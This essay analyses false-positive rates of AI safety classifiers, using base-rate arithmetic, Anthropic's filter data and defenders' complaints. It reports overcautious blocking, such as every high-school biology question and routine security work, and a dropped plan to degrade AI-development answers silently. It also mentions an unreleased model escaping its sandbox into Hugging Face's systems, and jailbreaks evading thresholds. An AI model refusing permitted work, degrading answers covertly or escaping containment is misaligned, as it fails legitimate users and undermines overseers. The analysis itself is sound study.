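The filter may still be worth having. It blocks about 105 legitimate messages for every attack it stops, which is a good trade if an attack does more than 105 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked message. In general, if a missed attack does harm H and a wrong block costs C, the provider should block any message whose probability p of being an attack satisfies

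p > C / (C + H).

The tolerable false-positive rate depends on the subject. If H is a million times C, as it might be for help with a biological weapon, a one-in-a-million chance that a message is harmful is enough to justify blocking it. If H is only ten times C, the provider should block the message only if that chance is above 9%.

### A second check on flagged messages

A provider can also use the first filter only to flag messages for a slower and more accurate check. Suppose the second check blocks 95% of the attacks it receives and 1% of the legitimate messages. The service then blocks 9,025 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate messages, so 47% of its blocks are correct. Compared with blocking everything the first filter flags, this lets through 475 more attacks but wrongly blocks 990,000 fewer messages.

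That 1% may be too low, because the legitimate messages that reach the second check are the ones that look most like attacks. If the second check wrongly confirms 10% of them, the service blocks about 100,000 legitimate messages, and only 8% of the messages it blocks are attacks.

Running the slow check only on flagged messages also saves a lot of computing. If the check takes two seconds, checking every message would keep about 23,000 machines busy all day, while checking only the flagged ones would take 23 machines.

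Anthropic's weapons filter works this way, with a probe that passes some messages on to a second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, recording what it would have blocked. The probe passed on 5.5% of real traffic, and the second classifier cleared more than 99% of that, leaving 0.05% of traffic flagged. At those rates, a service with a billion messages a day would run 55 million second checks and block 500,000 messages. If one message in 100,000 were an attack, at most 10,000 of those blocks, or 2%, could be correct.

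The first stage must use very little computation because it processes all traffic. In an earlier version with two separate classifiers, only about 10% of traffic reached the second one, but the first still accounted for about 77% of the computation. The probe that replaced it uses far less. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

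### Two overlapping sets of scores

Filters usually give each message a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores of legitimate messages form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of an attack's prompts form a curve of the same width around d. With the threshold at t, the filter blocks a share Φ(d − t) of those prompts and a share 1 − Φ(t) of legitimate messages, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

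d might be 6 for a recognisable attack, where the two curves barely overlap, and 2 for an attack that reads like ordinary use, where they overlap heavily. The table gives the number of legitimate messages blocked per billion.

| Attacks caught | Recognisable attack (d = 6) | Natural attack (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 23 million |
| 95% | 6,700 | 361 million |
| 99% | 120,000 | 628 million |

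A provider can stop nearly all uses of the recognisable attack with hardly any user noticing. For the natural attack, raising the share stopped from half to 95% blocks another 338 million legitimate messages, or about 75,000 for each extra attack stopped if all 10,000 of the day's attacks are of this kind. Real scores do not form such neat curves, so the exact figures should not be taken literally, but the gap between the columns shows why a natural attack is hard to block even when the provider knows about it.

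Like lowering the threshold, better training can help catch more attacks, because it can move the curves apart. If d rises from 2 to 3, the share of legitimate messages blocked when catching 95% of the natural attack falls from 36% to 9%.

It is uncertain how far training can separate harmless prompts from malicious ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers were good at telling ordinary prompts from malicious ones. They did badly on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and using 1,000 examples of each kind instead of 100 made no difference. More powerful classifiers may do better, but the result suggests that more examples alone will not always remove the overlap. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters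 on several AI platforms and found that they often misclassified requests to review code.

### What the test traffic looked like

Published false-positive rates for current filters range from a fraction of a percent to more than a third, largely because the tests used very different messages. *CT0* (2026) describes a filter that takes about 8 milliseconds per request. At one threshold, it caught 88.9% of harmful requests and blocked 6.7% of harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it caught 95.5% and blocked 16.2%.

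Adding a second check helped less than we might expect from the earlier arithmetic. When a language model judged the requests with uncertain scores, the system caught 94.4% of the harmful requests and blocked 14.8% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold gave nearly the same result, whereas the second check required the language model to read about a third of all requests. A second check is worth adding only if it can distinguish harmful from harmless requests where the first cannot.

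The test used 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that resembled jailbreaks. Because nine in ten requests were attacks, 98% of the system's blocks were correct. With the same error rates and one attack in 100,000 requests, about one block in 16,000 would be correct. On a public service, attacks are rare but most legitimate messages look nothing like a jailbreak, so neither figure applies there. Luo and Han's set of defences wrongly blocked about 8% of 250 harmless prompts in a similarly hard test.

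Anthropic's 0.05% comes from real users, so it is much better evidence of how many legitimate requests a public service would block. However, it covers only weapons, and filters for other subjects block additional requests. It also includes any real attacks that were blocked. Public collections of real conversations may be a fair substitute for a provider's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier filters to block 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and those filters blocked 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic.

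A low average rate of wrong blocks can still mean that a few users are blocked often. If all the wrong blocks fell on the 1% of messages that concern chemistry or biology, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those messages were wrongly blocked. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Anthropic's safety margin

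Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak lowers every request's score by 1. If the provider has set the threshold 1 lower than it otherwise would, it still blocks the harmful requests, and the attacker gains only answers to requests in the margin. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 4 would get past this margin.

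At launch, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This per-session rate is not comparable with the per-request rate of 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering a filter, about 5% of sessions with 50 requests would trigger it at least once.

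The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic initially blocked almost every query. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous outside test, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
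| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary requests are blocked, and with only 15 questions per subject, the rate for each is rough. Even so, a filter that blocks every school biology question is probably reacting to the subject rather than to signs of danger.

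Anthropic knew that the filter would frustrate biologists, but it reasoned that narrowing the filter before release would delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

### How the margin changed

Anthropic has adjusted the filters several times since the launch.

| 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Late June | New classifier after the Amazon report | More harmless requests flagged in routine coding and debugging |
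| August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic did not say how many extra coding requests the June repair flagged, so outsiders cannot work out how many legitimate requests the company blocked to stop a technique it considered minor.

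The August revision took several weeks, and Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical work. Molecular design, virology and toxicology stayed blocked, so the model was still of little use for professional drug development. Anthropic says the new classifier can better distinguish harmless requests from ones with both good and bad uses. In effect, the company moved the two curves apart and raised the threshold. It says it checked that the classifier still generally blocks harmful requests, but it did not publish the share of attacks caught before and after the revision.

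Anthropic widened the margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, yet its *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false positives. Both are possible if the classifier improved, but Anthropic had also changed which requests it intended to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for flaws in source code, which mostly helps the people who maintain it, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. When a provider permits a new kind of request, its filters can make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate on the rest.

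To measure how often defensive work is blocked, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from two older Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than the less capable Opus 5. The sessions came from real users, but the sample leaves out people who had already stopped using Claude for security work because of refusals. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API. That test ran without the extra production filters, so it measures the model's own refusals rather than what users of the service experience.

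Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that with Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in early tests on Anthropic's own products. Together with the overall drop of 55%, this implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, better classifiers could have avoided much of the earlier blocking of legitimate requests, and harmful and harmless requests overlapped less than the first filters suggested.

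### The complaint from defenders

Security professionals need help with many of the tasks that these filters block. David Bianco of Cisco's security research group Talos calls the time they lose to refusals a "safety penalty" (*The safety penalty*, 2026). His example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, so Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Most companies could not have switched so easily.

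Blocking requests to demonstrate a flaw can also leave defenders unsure whether the flaw matters. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A suspected flaw may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. Chris Thompson, who runs the firm RemoteThreat, says that refusals push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open models. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports both views. It also reports that Crowdfense looks for flaws on local systems, partly because an unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars and the firm does not want it to leave its network.

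The security researcher Joshua Saxe goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) and argues that the restrictions make people less safe overall. Saxe reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, control the software under attack and can check it before release, and that serious attackers are unlikely to rely on a service that monitors them when open models are only a few months behind. Saxe would make the strongest capabilities widely available and rely on monitoring and quick responses to abuse.

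This argument is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. Blocking such a task prevents little harm, because an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, while the refusal still burdens the defender. The argument is weaker for tasks that only the newest models can do. A few months may be enough for an attacker to exploit flaws that nobody else can find, and responding after the model has answered cannot undo the help it gave. Anthropic's categories for security requests make roughly this distinction, although its safety margin has also caught routine work.

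### Verified access and weaker models

Providers have tried to block fewer legitimate requests from defenders by verifying who they are. A request is less likely to be an attack if the provider has checked the sender's identity and employer, so the provider can justify a higher threshold for blocking it. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, classifiers block fewer requests from approved defenders. Anthropic has similar programmes for security and the life sciences. It also sells Claude Security, which uses the less restricted Mythos model to look for flaws in a customer's code, and business customers can buy it without going through verification.

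Verified users still face obstacles. OpenAI limits some approvals to a particular person or service, project and model, so a colleague may need separate approval during an emergency. Security professionals told InternetUA that even after verification, the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. An attacker who stole a verified account would also get the higher threshold.

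For everyone else, a weaker model can answer the blocked request. Fable 5.2, for example, sends security requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. This fallback lowers C, the harm from a wrong block, and so justifies blocking more.

Outside tests give some idea of what users lose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the filters diverted to it. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. The two groups contained different tasks, so the five-point gap is only a rough measure of the loss.

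Blocking also affects people who are not doing security work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, because Fable's cybersecurity filters triggered on unrelated tasks.

A user who knows about the switch can at least try another model or report the mistake. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests related to developing leading AI models, without telling users. The software developer Simon Willison reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says customers can see in their request logs which model answered, and asks them to report rerouting they think is wrong.
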